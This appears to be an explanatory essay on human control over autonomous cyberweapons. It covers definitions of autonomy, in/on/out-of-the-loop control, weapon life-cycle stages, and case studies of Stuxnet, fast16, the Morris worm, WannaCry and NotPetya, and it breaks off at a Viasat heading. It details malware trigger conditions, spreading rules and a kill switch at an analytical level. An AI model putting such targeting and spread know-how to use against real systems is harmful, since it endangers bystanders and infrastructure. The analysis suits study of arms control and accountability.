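# Human control over autonomous cyberweapons that make decisions after launch

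## What an autonomous cyberweapon is and where people take part

A cyberweapon is software used to do harm by destroying or altering data, shutting down a service, or making computer-controlled machinery damage itself. The word has no settled meaning. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, uses "cyber operations" instead because the field had no standard terminology.

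An autonomous cyberweapon is harmful software that, once a state or another actor releases it, selects targets or actions without a person approving each one. Its makers give it a goal, a description of the target and a set of instructions. After release (the moment it starts running outside their own systems), it applies those instructions to whatever it meets. Many other cyberattacks need a person throughout, because an intruder has to enter each command, read the result and decide what to do next, and the attack stops if the intruder does. The best-known autonomous cyberweapon is Stuxnet, a self-copying program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010.

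Armed forces have practical reasons to give up step-by-step control of a cyberweapon. One is that a cyber system may have to respond within milliseconds, as Tim McFarland, a legal researcher at the University of Queensland, points out in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). The editors write in their introduction that a human who second-guessed every step would defeat the purpose. Another reason is that the software may have to work where nobody can reach it. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, describes a NATO research group's plan for a defensive program aboard a drone whose communications an enemy has disrupted. Because no expert can be contacted, the program has to find and destroy the hostile software mostly by itself.

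### Which software counts as autonomous

Haataja defines an autonomous cyber capability as software that can act in its environment toward a predetermined goal without direct or real-time human control. The definition covers software that follows prewritten if-then instructions and software that uses machine learning to derive its rules from data. It would also cover an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools. Haataja does not distinguish between techniques because the law is mostly about effects, whatever produced them.

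This definition of autonomy is broad. It covers Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, by repairing its own flaws and attacking its rivals' software with no human help. It also covers the ordinary firewall, which admits or blocks traffic at the edge of a network by preset criteria, usually without the user knowing it is there. A firewall is autonomous in Haataja's sense but plainly not a weapon, so the definition of an autonomous cyberweapon must also include harm. McFarland accepts that the same reasoning arguably extends to thermostats and land mines, which "select" a victim with a pressure sensor.

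Others define autonomy more strictly. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom Haataja cites, hold that an agent lacks autonomy if it relies on its designer's prior knowledge, so an autonomous agent has to learn. Vignard likewise saw machine learning as the difference between an automated weapon and one with significant autonomy, but noted in the same paper that "automated" network defences already ran too fast for people to watch in real time. In 2017, Britain's defence ministry set an even stricter test, under which an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and use that understanding to decide on a course of action.

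All of these narrower definitions exclude a weapon that follows fixed rules, however long it runs alone. That exclusion is a mistake when the question is human control. If a weapon is running in a network that nobody can reach, no person can control its decisions at that moment, whether its rules are fixed or learned. The difference is that somebody could have read the fixed rules beforehand.

McFarland goes further and denies that autonomy is an absence of control, arguing that a computer only carries out stored instructions. A programmer who writes the rule "if X happens, do A, otherwise do B" has already chosen what the program will do in each case, even if the program looks from outside as though it is choosing. McFarland imagines a weapon that holds a description of a certain type of database, attacks when it finds a match and otherwise keeps searching. Its developers selected the targets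 and the conditions for attacking them before the weapon ran.

McFarland takes the same view of software that adapts. Its designers supply higher-level instructions for changing the lower-level steps, and they may not know exactly which steps the program is following at a given time. Even when a program keeps learning after release, McFarland treats the learning process as an expression of the operator's intent. On this view, autonomy is control that people apply in advance instead of in real time.

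McFarland is right about where the behaviour comes from, but that doesn't mean anybody could foresee it. According to McFarland's own chapter, people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot reasonably foresee the exact steps it will take. So the more autonomous the weapon, the less its makers may have known about what their advance control would produce. Knowing where the behaviour comes from may be enough for a lawyer who wants to stop people blaming the software, but it isn't enough for a commander who has to keep the damage within limits.

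*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) similarly argues that autonomy cannot mean independence from people, because people program and deploy these weapons and can supervise them. The paper places weapons on a continuum of autonomy. Toward the low end, a weapon follows pre-established algorithms and predetermined scenarios, or acts under human authorisation or supervision. Toward the high end, it adapts and learns in complex surroundings and has no communication with a person after launch.

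A weapon can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Stuxnet, which Buchan and Tsagourias offer as an example of a highly autonomous weapon, followed instructions its makers had written in advance, but it had no contact with its makers inside Natanz. Buchan and Tsagourias support the claim that people can supervise such weapons by citing a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, but the passage they cite concerned unmanned vehicles. Software inside a network with no outside connection may have no supervisor.

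A weapon can be autonomous in some functions but not others, so it also makes little sense to label the whole weapon either way. McFarland describes a cyberweapon that locates and identifies targets by itself but must wait for a person's confirmation before attacking them.

Diplomats have worked on definitions of autonomous weapons in general, mostly with physical ones in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a definition, which its representative Georgia Hinds gave in evidence to the UK Parliament: a weapon system that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) uses a similar test in its *Rolling text* (2025), under which a weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets or if its users can employ it merely to damage objects.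 A weapon with fixed rules therefore passes the test. It is less clear whether software alone passes, because the draft describes a combination of weapons and technological components and never mentions cyberweapons. The wording is provisional. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that states failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate for a treaty because of US and Russian opposition.

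### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system observes, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve the action. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. *Command Responsibility* (2021), drawing on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, uses "out of the loop" to mean that nobody can give the weapon any input once it is running.

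In practice, people and software share control in several ways. Software may list options for a person to choose from, recommend one, start acting but allow an override, or finish the whole task with or without reporting afterwards. The arrangement can change during an operation, for instance when a program that normally runs unassisted refers an unexpected problem to its operator. McFarland concludes that one weapon may operate at several levels of autonomy at once, for different tasks.

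A worse problem is that the labels describe only the moment of action. Two weapons that run with nobody in contact both have a human out of the loop, even if their designers exercised very different amounts of control. One team might write a narrow target description, test it against a faithful copy of the target's equipment and set a date for the weapon to shut down, while the other writes a loose description and tests it on whatever equipment it has.

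The label "out of the loop" omits human choices, some of them made well above the designers. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) describes how people take critical decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, and how decisions at one level influence the others. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) stresses the human decisions about when and how to employ an autonomous weapon under the conditions at the time. The lawyer William Boothby, whom McFarland quotes, gives the example of an autonomous aircraft. People chose the area and hours of its search, limited the length of its mission by how much they fuelled it, and decided how good a match the sensors must find before an attack.

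The label "in the loop" can also overstate how much control a person has. Someone who has a few seconds to approve a target and no way to check it is in the loop but has little control. Most participants in the UN debate agree that control has to mean more than the chance to abort an attack at the last moment, according to the UNIDIR introduction in Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020).

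This fuller standard is usually called meaningful human control. It requires people to control a weapon well enough that its effects reflect their judgement and they can answer for those effects. States and scholars dispute its exact content, but in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), Merel Ekelhof found many parallels between it and rival phrases. In its *Autonomous weapons* statement of November 2026, the ICRC still urged states to preserve meaningful human control.

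### The stages of a weapon's life

The people involved are the designer, the commander and the operator. The designer, usually a team, specifies, writes and tests the weapon and sets its decision rules, the instructions that determine what the software does when it meets a given condition. Analysts at the security company Symantec guessed that Stuxnet had five to ten core developers, not counting testers and managers. The commander authorises the operation and sets its limits. The operator releases the weapon and, where possible, watches or stops it.

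In 2018, delegations to the GGE on LAWS divided human control into four phases: research and development; testing and review; deployment and command; and use, including the ability to stop the weapon after release. Some wanted to add national policy at the beginning and an assessment at the end, according to the group's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). The UK government describes a similar series of checks from first concept to the decision to deploy. For a cyberweapon, it helps to split the later phases further, because its release, operation and effects can be far apart in time and place.

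| Stage | Who decides | What they decide | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Government and commander | The effect they want, and against whom | Everything, including whether to build the weapon |
| Design | Designer | The target description, decision rules, built-in limits and any means of abort | All of the software |
| Testing and legal review | Testers and military lawyers | Whether the weapon behaves as its makers intend, and whether its use would be lawful | The software, by sending it back for redesign; the conditions of use |
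| Authorisation | Commander, with advisers | Whether to attack, when, and within what limits | The timing, and any settings that the designer left adjustable |
| Release | Operator | Whether conditions still fit the commander's order | Whether and when to start |
| Running | Operator, if there is a connection | Whether to step in while the software applies its rules | Whatever the design and the connection allow, which may be nothing |
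| Effect | Nobody at that moment | Nothing; the software acts when it detects the conditions in its rules | The extent of the harm, if someone notices in time |
| Aftermath | Commander, investigators, courts | What happened, who answers for it and what needs repair | Later versions and later operations |

The early rows matter more for cyberweapons than for most weapons. A missile's maker does not usually know what it will hit, because a commander picks the target later. Liivoja and Väljataga observe that offensive cyberweapons are generally single-use and made to order, so their makers can study the circumstances of use and the expected effects in some detail. This helps with control, but it also means that the designer writes the target into the weapon and so makes part of what would otherwise be a commander's decision, perhaps months earlier. The commander still has to approve that choice,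 but most commanders will depend on someone else to explain what the code treats as a match.

Design also determines what everyone can do later. Delegations in 2018 noted that hardware and software have to let an operator exercise control, through specific instruments and procedures that allow human input. An operator can abort only if designers included that function, and a commander can impose a time limit only if the software can keep to it.

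Testing and legal review give people outside the design team their first chance to object. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires states that are party to the treaty to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In *Autonomous Weapons*, the defence minister Goldie (2022) told Parliament that serving military lawyers carry out these reviews in Britain. A review covers only the version the lawyers examined, so under the GGE on LAWS draft of 2025, states should also review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages its targets.

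At authorisation, the commander turns a general capability into a particular attack. The same draft lists limits that states can place on an attack: the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. In *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 particularly emphasises duration, area and understanding the target profile, meaning what will trigger the weapon, including things that match by mistake. A commander can explain the purpose of an order to soldiers and expect questions when it stops making sense, but Buchan and Tsagourias note that command over a cyberweapon works only through technical means.

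Release is the last decision that a person is certain to make. Delegations in 2018 thought the operator should know the weapon's characteristics, have assurance that they suit the environment and have enough reliable information to make a conscious decision. They also wanted at least an intermittent communication link between the weapon and the chain of command, which is impossible when the target network has no outside connection. Every action between release and effect then follows from rules or learning procedures that people set before release, for a network that may have changed since.

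Afterwards, investigators have to work out what the software did and whose decision led to it. The 2018 GGE on LAWS discussion listed the ability to record, audit and explain a weapon's behaviour among the requirements for accountability. Those abilities also depend on choices the designer made before release.

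## How decisions fixed at design time act after release

A decision rule lets software apply a human judgement when no person is there. The designer first imagines a situation in which the weapon should act, such as when it has reached a computer in an enemy's weapons laboratory. Software cannot recognise an enemy or a laboratory, so the designer picks signs that it can measure and that normally accompany the situation, then fixes the response. After release, the software carries out that response if its measurements match the signs, without checking whether the designer's reason for the rule still holds.

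### A measurement in place of a judgement

The sabotage tool fast16 shows how much judgement a designer can put into one number. Its code dates from about 2005, but the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis only in April 2026. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* reported that the tool falsified computer simulations of explosions, almost certainly to slow someone's nuclear weapons research. The simulation programs also had innocent uses, such as modelling car crashes, so finding one on a computer was little evidence of weapons research. The tool therefore acted only on simulations of high explosives, and a central part of it changed the results only when the density of the simulated material reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium can reach that density only when an implosion device compresses it.

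That sign identifies a kind of calculation, regardless of who runs it or why. According to the trigger conditions Symantec published, the same simulation in an American weapons laboratory would also have triggered fast16. The choice of release network, and a rule that kept the tool from leaving that network, aimed it at one country. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter quotes the physicist David Albright, who thought that the timing and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran but could not exclude North Korea or Syria.

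The signs a weapon uses to recognize its target can also go out of date. Fast16's developers tailored it to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and they seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the new version for their odd results and went back to the old one. If so, as the researchers suggested to Zetter, the developers may have been getting intelligence whenever the engineers switched versions. Fast16 would have done nothing on a version its developers had not yet covered, whatever the engineers were simulating.

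A rule can also act when the situation it was written for does not exist, which is usually a worse mistake than missing a target. Vignard recounts an allegation by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, that MonsterMind, a programme of the US National Security Agency, might come to include an automatic counterstrike against the source of an attack. Such a rule would be meant to strike back at an attacking country, but it would identify that country by the computer from which the attack seems to come, and the attacker may have taken over a bystander's computer. Snowden warned that an error could start a war by accident.

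Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that autonomous cyber agents lack contextual judgement and can be brittle, meaning that a changed detail in their inputs can arbitrarily change what they do. Fixed rules are consistent, but they produce the same response to the same signs even when a person on the spot would have noticed something odd and held back.

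### What Stuxnet's designers had to settle in advance

The designers of Stuxnet had to settle nearly everything before release because the plant at Natanz had no internet connection. The operators could send instructions and new versions from their servers to copies on connected computers. But Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) concluded that the most important computer, which engineers used to program the plant's machinery, probably had no outside connection. The designers therefore put every function the sabotage needed into the software itself.

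The designers had to make at least four kinds of choice this way. Symantec found signs of these choices in the code. Nobody has published the designers' reasoning, so the judgements in the second column are inferences from what the software did.

| Choice | The judgement behind it | The sign | What the software could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the target | This is the Iranian enrichment plant | A certain type of controller connected to at least 33 motor drives from one or both of two makers, running within an expected range of speeds | What the motors were for |
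| Where to spread | This computer may lead to the plant | A local network or removable drive in common with an infected computer | Whether the computer's owner had any connection with the plant |
| When to act | The plant is running normally | About 13 days at the expected speeds | Whether the commander still wanted the attack |
| When to stop | The operation is over | The date 24 June 2012 | Whether the attack had succeeded or become public |

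Such specific rules took long preparation. The industrial security analyst Ralph Langner concluded in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the designers must have tested Stuxnet on working centrifuges containing real uranium gas, because empty ones respond differently. David Sanger gave a compatible account in the *New York Times* in 2012. D'Ascanio reprints parts of it as a teaching case in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2015). Sanger's sources, unnamed participants in the operation, said that the United States and Israel had developed the weapon and that American laboratories had tested it on centrifuges surrendered by Libya. Zetter dates a successful test to early 2006 and writes that President George W. Bush authorised the operation after learning the results.

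At first, people also chose which computers the weapon would reach. Zetter reports that a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007. Langner found that the early version needed someone to install it or open an infected file, whereas a version from 2009 could spread by itself. He thinks that either the attackers could no longer get it directly onto the machines of authorised staff, or the equipment they now wanted to damage had been set up by other firms they could not reach. In either case, the weapon's rules for spreading now determined which computers it reached, a choice previously made by someone with access to the right machines.

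### A narrow rule for damage

Stuxnet's designers also decided beforehand how much damage it should do, and they limited the harm differently in each of its two sabotage routines. The earlier routine raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It started only under a very specific combination of conditions in the plant, then monitored the machines closely so that it could stop before they failed all at once. Langner, who calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon", thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out over time, partly because sudden mass destruction would have exposed the sabotage.

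This precision made the routine fragile. Langner points out that almost any change to the plant's layout could have made it ineffective, and that Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group. Symantec's analysts found the same routine inactive in later versions and thought it looked unfinished, though they allowed that it might once have worked. Two years later, Langner identified it as a remnant of the first attack.

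The second routine interfered with the speed of the motors and had a much simpler trigger. After about 13 days of normal running, it disturbed the motors for 15 minutes, then let the plant return to normal. About 27 days later, it disturbed them again for 50 minutes. This routine followed times the designers had fixed, whereas the earlier one responded to the state of the machines. Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, noted in a December 2010 report, which D'Ascanio also reprints, that a centrifuge might not reach the speed that would certainly destroy it before the 15 minutes ran out. The group also did not know how the plant's control system would respond.

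Even so, the targeting was narrow. One of the two motor-drive makers was Iranian and the other Finnish, and probably very few sites had enough of their drives running at the right speeds on the right type of controller. On a computer without that equipment, the damaging part had nothing to act on.

The rule was so narrow that experts could read its conditions in detail, but it did not contain its purpose. In its opening summary, Symantec described the target as an industrial control system, probably in Iran, "such as a gas pipeline or power plant". The analysts connected the arrangement of the equipment with centrifuges only later in the dossier. They had to work out the purpose from outside knowledge, which the software could not do.

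How much damage Stuxnet caused is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. Sanger's unnamed sources also put the number at nearly 1,000, out of 5,000 then spinning, but attributed the damage to a new version sent in during the summer of 2010, after the worm had become public. Symantec's 3,280 samples included no version built after April 2010, so the public forensic record does not support that part of Sanger's account, although an unrecovered later version may exist. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the troubles at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

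### A loose rule for spread

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, with traffic from more than 155 countries. About 60 per cent of the computers were in Iran. The count left out computers that could not contact the attackers' servers, and reports of new infections in Iran stopped on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the connection. The true total was therefore higher, and Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) puts it in the hundreds of thousands. But a SecurityWeek writer, using data from the security firm ESET, called the worldwide infections tiny compared with those of Conficker, another computer worm.

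Each copy of Stuxnet logged the computers it had passed through, so analysts could trace infections back to their source. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky later identified the five organisations. Four worked in industrial automation, and the fifth was most probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges. The attackers had therefore chosen the starting points carefully, but after that the worm spread according to the rule they had built into it.

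How far the infections then spread depended on circumstances that the rule did not test. The attackers infected Behpajooh, one of the automation firms, three times. The infections of June 2009 and May 2010 hardly spread. The infection of March 2010 started the worldwide outbreak, and its version accounts for 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec traced. Yet the May version was almost identical to the March version.

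Kaspersky's explanation is that the March infection passed in April from Behpajooh to another company, most likely Iran's largest steelmaker. The steelmaker had an enormous number of computers and links to dozens of other enterprises, and by July this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Symantec suggested that the March copy might have entered a less secure department, or that the recovered samples were unrepresentative. If Kaspersky is right, a local infection spread globally through one business relationship, which the designers could hardly have tested for beforehand.

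Stuxnet's designers included some limits on its spread. A copy on a removable drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and Langner found that Stuxnet never searched for random computers on the internet. These limits affected how fast the software spread and by what route, but none depended on whether the next computer had anything to do with Natanz.

The designers of Stuxnet had tight control over the damaging effect and weak control over the spread, even though they wrote rules for both in advance. They knew the plant in detail, so they could list many signs for recognizing it, but they did not know whose laptop would eventually carry the software inside. A spreading rule strict enough to spare bystanders might have excluded the one computer they needed. Symantec thought the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere as necessary for reaching the target. Langner adds that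 wide spread might have led them to secret nuclear sites they did not know about.

Stuxnet's loose rule for spread was tolerable because its rule for damage was narrow. If malware does damage as indiscriminately as it spreads, the victims are whoever happens to be connected, as in the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017. Stuxnet's spread still caused some harm. Zetter writes that it crashed computers outside Natanz, and that people discovered it only after the crashes began, by which time it had gone undetected for three years.

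Fast16's designers confined its spread to the target's network, so someone had to get the tool into that network, and it could not reach another on its own. This confinement may be part of the reason it stayed out of public view until 2017, when a reference to it appeared in leaked National Security Agency tools.

### Competing accounts of the escape

Accounts differ on whether Stuxnet was meant to spread so far. The best-known is Sanger's article, which draws on 18 months of interviews with anonymous sources, according to Datamation's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. Those sources said officials learned in the summer of 2010 that the worm had left Natanz, which was never supposed to happen. They blamed a coding error. The worm had infected an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and connected the computer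 to the internet, the worm "failed to recognize that its environment had changed". One of President Obama's briefers suspected that Israel had modified the code.

That phrase about the environment describes the weakness of any decision rule, since software can respond to leaving a building only if its designers gave it a way to detect that it is outside. But the forensic evidence is against the rest of the story. Langner points out that an infected controller held only the part of Stuxnet that did the damage, not the part that infected computers, so the engineer's computer could not have caught the worm from one. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec reached a similar conclusion from the worm's logs, which showed that every infection had begun outside the plant.

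Langner instead explains the spread through ordinary business contact. Contractors who worked at Natanz carried infected laptops to and from their other clients. Some of those clients had remote connections to offices abroad, so software that spread only within trusted networks could still reach other continents. Symantec likewise attributed the spread beyond the first five organisations to those organisations' collaboration with partners.

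In *Another Stuxnet Post*, Schneier relays a claim by Larry Constantine, a critic of Sanger's book, that Stuxnet never escaped into the wild because it moved only between closely connected organisations. Constantine is right about the route, but the worm reached 100,000 computers, which counts as escaping in the ordinary sense of the word.

The contractor account is better supported because it rests on code and logs that more than one company has examined. Sanger's sources may still have described the White House meeting accurately, since surprised officials can give a president the wrong explanation. The route matters less for human control than one remark those sources reported. The briefer who suspected an Israeli modification reportedly added, "we don't know if we were part of that activity". If so, the president's advisers could not tell him who had written the rules in a weapon he had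 authorised.

Kaspersky and Langner agree on most of the facts but interpret them differently. Kaspersky says that the attackers lost control of the worm because of "certain errors or design flaws". Langner thinks that the attackers anticipated the spread and accepted it, because infected computers reported back to their servers, which let them watch the spread closely. This feature suggests that the attackers expected infections outside the plant, but it is much weaker evidence that they expected the worm to reach 155 countries.

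According to Sanger's sources, Obama considered whether the escape had endangered the operation and ordered the attacks to continue. Langner doubts there was much left to decide, because the attackers had no technical means of stopping the weapon. They could have stopped sending new attack routines, but nothing in the software could disable the code on controllers already infected. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked contact with the attackers' servers, which ended their remaining online control. The stop date still applied, so Stuxnet would infect no new computers after 24 June 2012. The designers had set that date without knowing that the worm would become public two years earlier.

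## Why the final effect can differ from what the designer intended

A designer writes a weapon's decision rules, but the rules take effect in networks that other people built and keep changing. The result can differ from what the designer intended because a rule is mistaken, the designer misunderstands the network, or bystanders depend on the same system as the target. Someone else may also obtain the weapon and use it for their own ends.

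Each of these causes has a well-documented case. Three of the cases are attacks that Western governments have attributed to states. The fourth, the Morris worm, was a student's program with no function meant to do damage. It is included because a court published both the rule that went wrong and what the student had expected, and no state has published anything comparable about its own weapons.

| Incident and cause | What the designer fixed | What the surroundings supplied | What resulted | Evidence of the intention |
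|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988: a mistaken rule | A check against duplicate copies, overridden one time in seven | Far more repeat checks than the author expected | Computers across the United States slowed down or crashed | A court's findings and the author's alarm that night |
| WannaCry, 2017: reuse by others | A US agency's means of entry, built for its own operations | Theft, new designers and computers without the latest repairs | More than 200,000 infected systems in 150 countries | Inferred |
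| NotPetya, 2017: a wrong picture of the network, if the wide damage was unwanted | Entry through Ukrainian software, automatic spread and no check of the target | Company networks that joined Ukrainian offices to the rest of the world | About $10 billion of damage in some 65 countries | Inferred from the code and the victims, and disputed |
| Viasat, 2022: a shared system | The disabling of modems on one satellite network | Civilian users of that network in other countries | Lost connections for tens of thousands of customers outside Ukraine | Inferred from the timing and the users |

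### A mistaken rule: the Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) onto the early internet. The best account of his design is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction.

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, using too little computing time to disrupt normal work. Because several copies would slow a computer down and eventually crash it, the worm checked each computer for an existing copy and did not install another if the computer reported one. But Morris worried that other programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

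Morris had another safeguard against a build-up of copies, because each copy died when its computer shut down, typically every week or two. According to the court, he underestimated how many times the worm would check the same computer. Both safeguards depended on that estimate, so both failed. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

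*The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) estimates that the worm hit at least one in 20 of the computers then on the internet. Others put the share at one in ten, or about 6,000 machines. All of this harm came from the worm's spread. A Cornell commission of inquiry disputed industry claims of $96 million in damage and pointed out that nobody had permanently lost any work or data.

Morris's intention is better documented than that of any state's designers, but some of it is still inferred. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reported that he declined to speak to the commission on his lawyer's advice. The commission also failed to reach a friend who knew him well. It worked from his computer files, telephone records and interviews with other people. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the commission concluded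 that he probably wanted the worm to spread undetected and did not want to clog the computers. One of the people he contacted that night described him as surprised and alarmed. His larger purpose is less clear. The court accepted that he meant to demonstrate weak security, but the commission rejected that idea.

The commission also found that Morris clearly should have known the worm would replicate uncontrollably, and accused him of "reckless disregard" for the consequences. He was reckless to release it on other people's computers, but he had foreseen the danger of duplicate copies and built in two safeguards. He then weakened one of them to stop other people from defeating the worm. He set the exception at one in seven without knowing how often the worm would use it, and nobody could have told from the rule alone that this was too high.

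### A tool in other hands: WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The tool was stolen, according to a case study by Columbia University's international affairs school (Columbia SIPA, 2022), and became public in 2017. That May, WannaCry used it to spread around the world, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. WannaCry was ransomware, which is malware that locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports that it hit more than 200,000 systems in 150 countries, including those of Britain's National Health Service. Britain and the United States attributed the attack to North Korea.

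The NSA has not published its plans for EternalBlue, but its designers almost certainly did not intend it to lock British hospitals out of their computers. Any limits the agency observed were presumably in its own orders and procedures, which a thief has no reason to follow. Other designers then built the stolen means of entry into a program that followed their own rules. The program was able to spread widely because many computer owners had not installed Microsoft's repair for the flaw, issued about two months before the outbreak.

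WannaCry's designers did not control how the outbreak ended. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found an unregistered web address in the code and registered it to study the infections. A rule in the code made the program stop if the address answered, and Hutchins learned only afterwards that he had triggered it. His registration held back new infections but did not unlock any files. Nayak and colleagues describe the rule as an accidental debugging artefact and the motive for the attack as apparently financial, but the makers have never explained either. Anyone who creates the condition in a decision rule will trigger it, even without knowing that the rule exists.

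### A wrong picture of the network: NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, and spread partly through the same stolen tool. Attackers had hidden it in an update of M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting program in Ukraine. The security company ESET (2017) described it as the latest in a series of similar attacks on Ukraine. Victims saw a demand for $300 in Bitcoin, but the ransom was a disguise, because the malware damaged computers irreversibly. In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed Russia (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*).

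NotPetya spread too fast for anyone to intervene. According to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and infected part of a major transit hub in 16 seconds. Within hours it had reached hospitals in Pennsylvania and a chocolate factory in Tasmania. Most of the organisations it hit were in Ukraine, where police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. But it did most of its damage abroad, as Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano point out in *Limiting Viral Spread* (2021).

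The best-known foreign victim was Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Others included the American drugmaker Merck, the delivery company TNT Express and the British advertising group WPP. Fortune (2017) also listed Rosneft, the Russian oil company.

The usual totals of $10 billion and 65 countries are less certain than they look. The $10 billion figure is a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to WIRED. The number of countries matches an early observation by Microsoft (2017), which saw more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encounter the malware and then found infections in another 64 countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reported a later Microsoft count of fewer than 20,000 infected machines, over 70 per cent of them in Ukraine. That count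 must be far too low, because Maersk alone reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers, and Elgan (2024) puts Merck's losses at about 40,000 computers. Microsoft presumably counted only machines that sent it data.

The attackers had chosen a Ukrainian program, M.E.Doc, as their way in, but multinational companies also used it to file their taxes in Ukraine, and their offices there shared networks with headquarters and branches abroad. Palo Alto Networks saw the malware cross borders inside such companies. WIRED reported that a Maersk finance executive in Odessa had asked for M.E.Doc on a single computer, and that this was enough to let NotPetya into the company's worldwide network.

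It is disputed whether the attackers wanted this, or at least accepted it. CyberScoop's *Early indications point to Sandworm hacking group for global ransomware attack* quotes ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov, who thought they had aimed at businesses in Ukraine and "apparently underestimated" how far the malware could spread. The headline of Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) likewise calls it a cyberweapon that "escaped". Rosneft was also a victim, which supports this view because Russia's military had no obvious reason to attack a Russian state oil company.

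Craig Williams of Cisco told WIRED that it was wishful thinking to call the damage accidental. He thought the attackers meant to warn companies against doing business in Ukraine. Kaminska and colleagues argue from the code that the makers made no attempt to limit the harm. The malware did not distinguish targets from bystanders before doing damage. It could also spread in more than one way, so keeping Windows up to date was not enough to protect a computer. The attackers had also used M.E.Doc to collect the official registration numbers of the organisations running it, which Kaminska and colleagues take as a sign that the attackers wanted the malware to spread widely and wanted to know whom they had reached.

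The registration numbers are weak evidence that the attackers intended to do damage abroad. The attackers could learn from them that a Ukrainian branch of Maersk used the program, but not how that branch's computers were connected to Copenhagen. A Wikipedia article, *2017 Ukraine ransomware attacks*, reports that some experts saw the software recognise particular systems and leave them alone, which suggested a more surgical aim. But sparing a few systems is very different from identifying a target, and a surgical attack would not have shut down a chocolate factory in Tasmania, as this one did.

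The code shows that NotPetya's makers built in no serious limit, but not how much damage they expected. If they overlooked the links between Ukrainian offices and the rest of the world, NotPetya is a clear case of attackers misunderstanding the network. If they knew about the links and did not care, they had accepted this kind of damage, and better knowledge would not have prevented it. The most likely explanation is a mix of the two. People who attack through software that foreign companies have to use must expect some foreign victims, but the makers probably did not expect $10 billion of damage or want to hit Rosneft. The White House's description of the attack as "reckless and indiscriminate" fits this reading well.

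### A target that bystanders also use: Viasat

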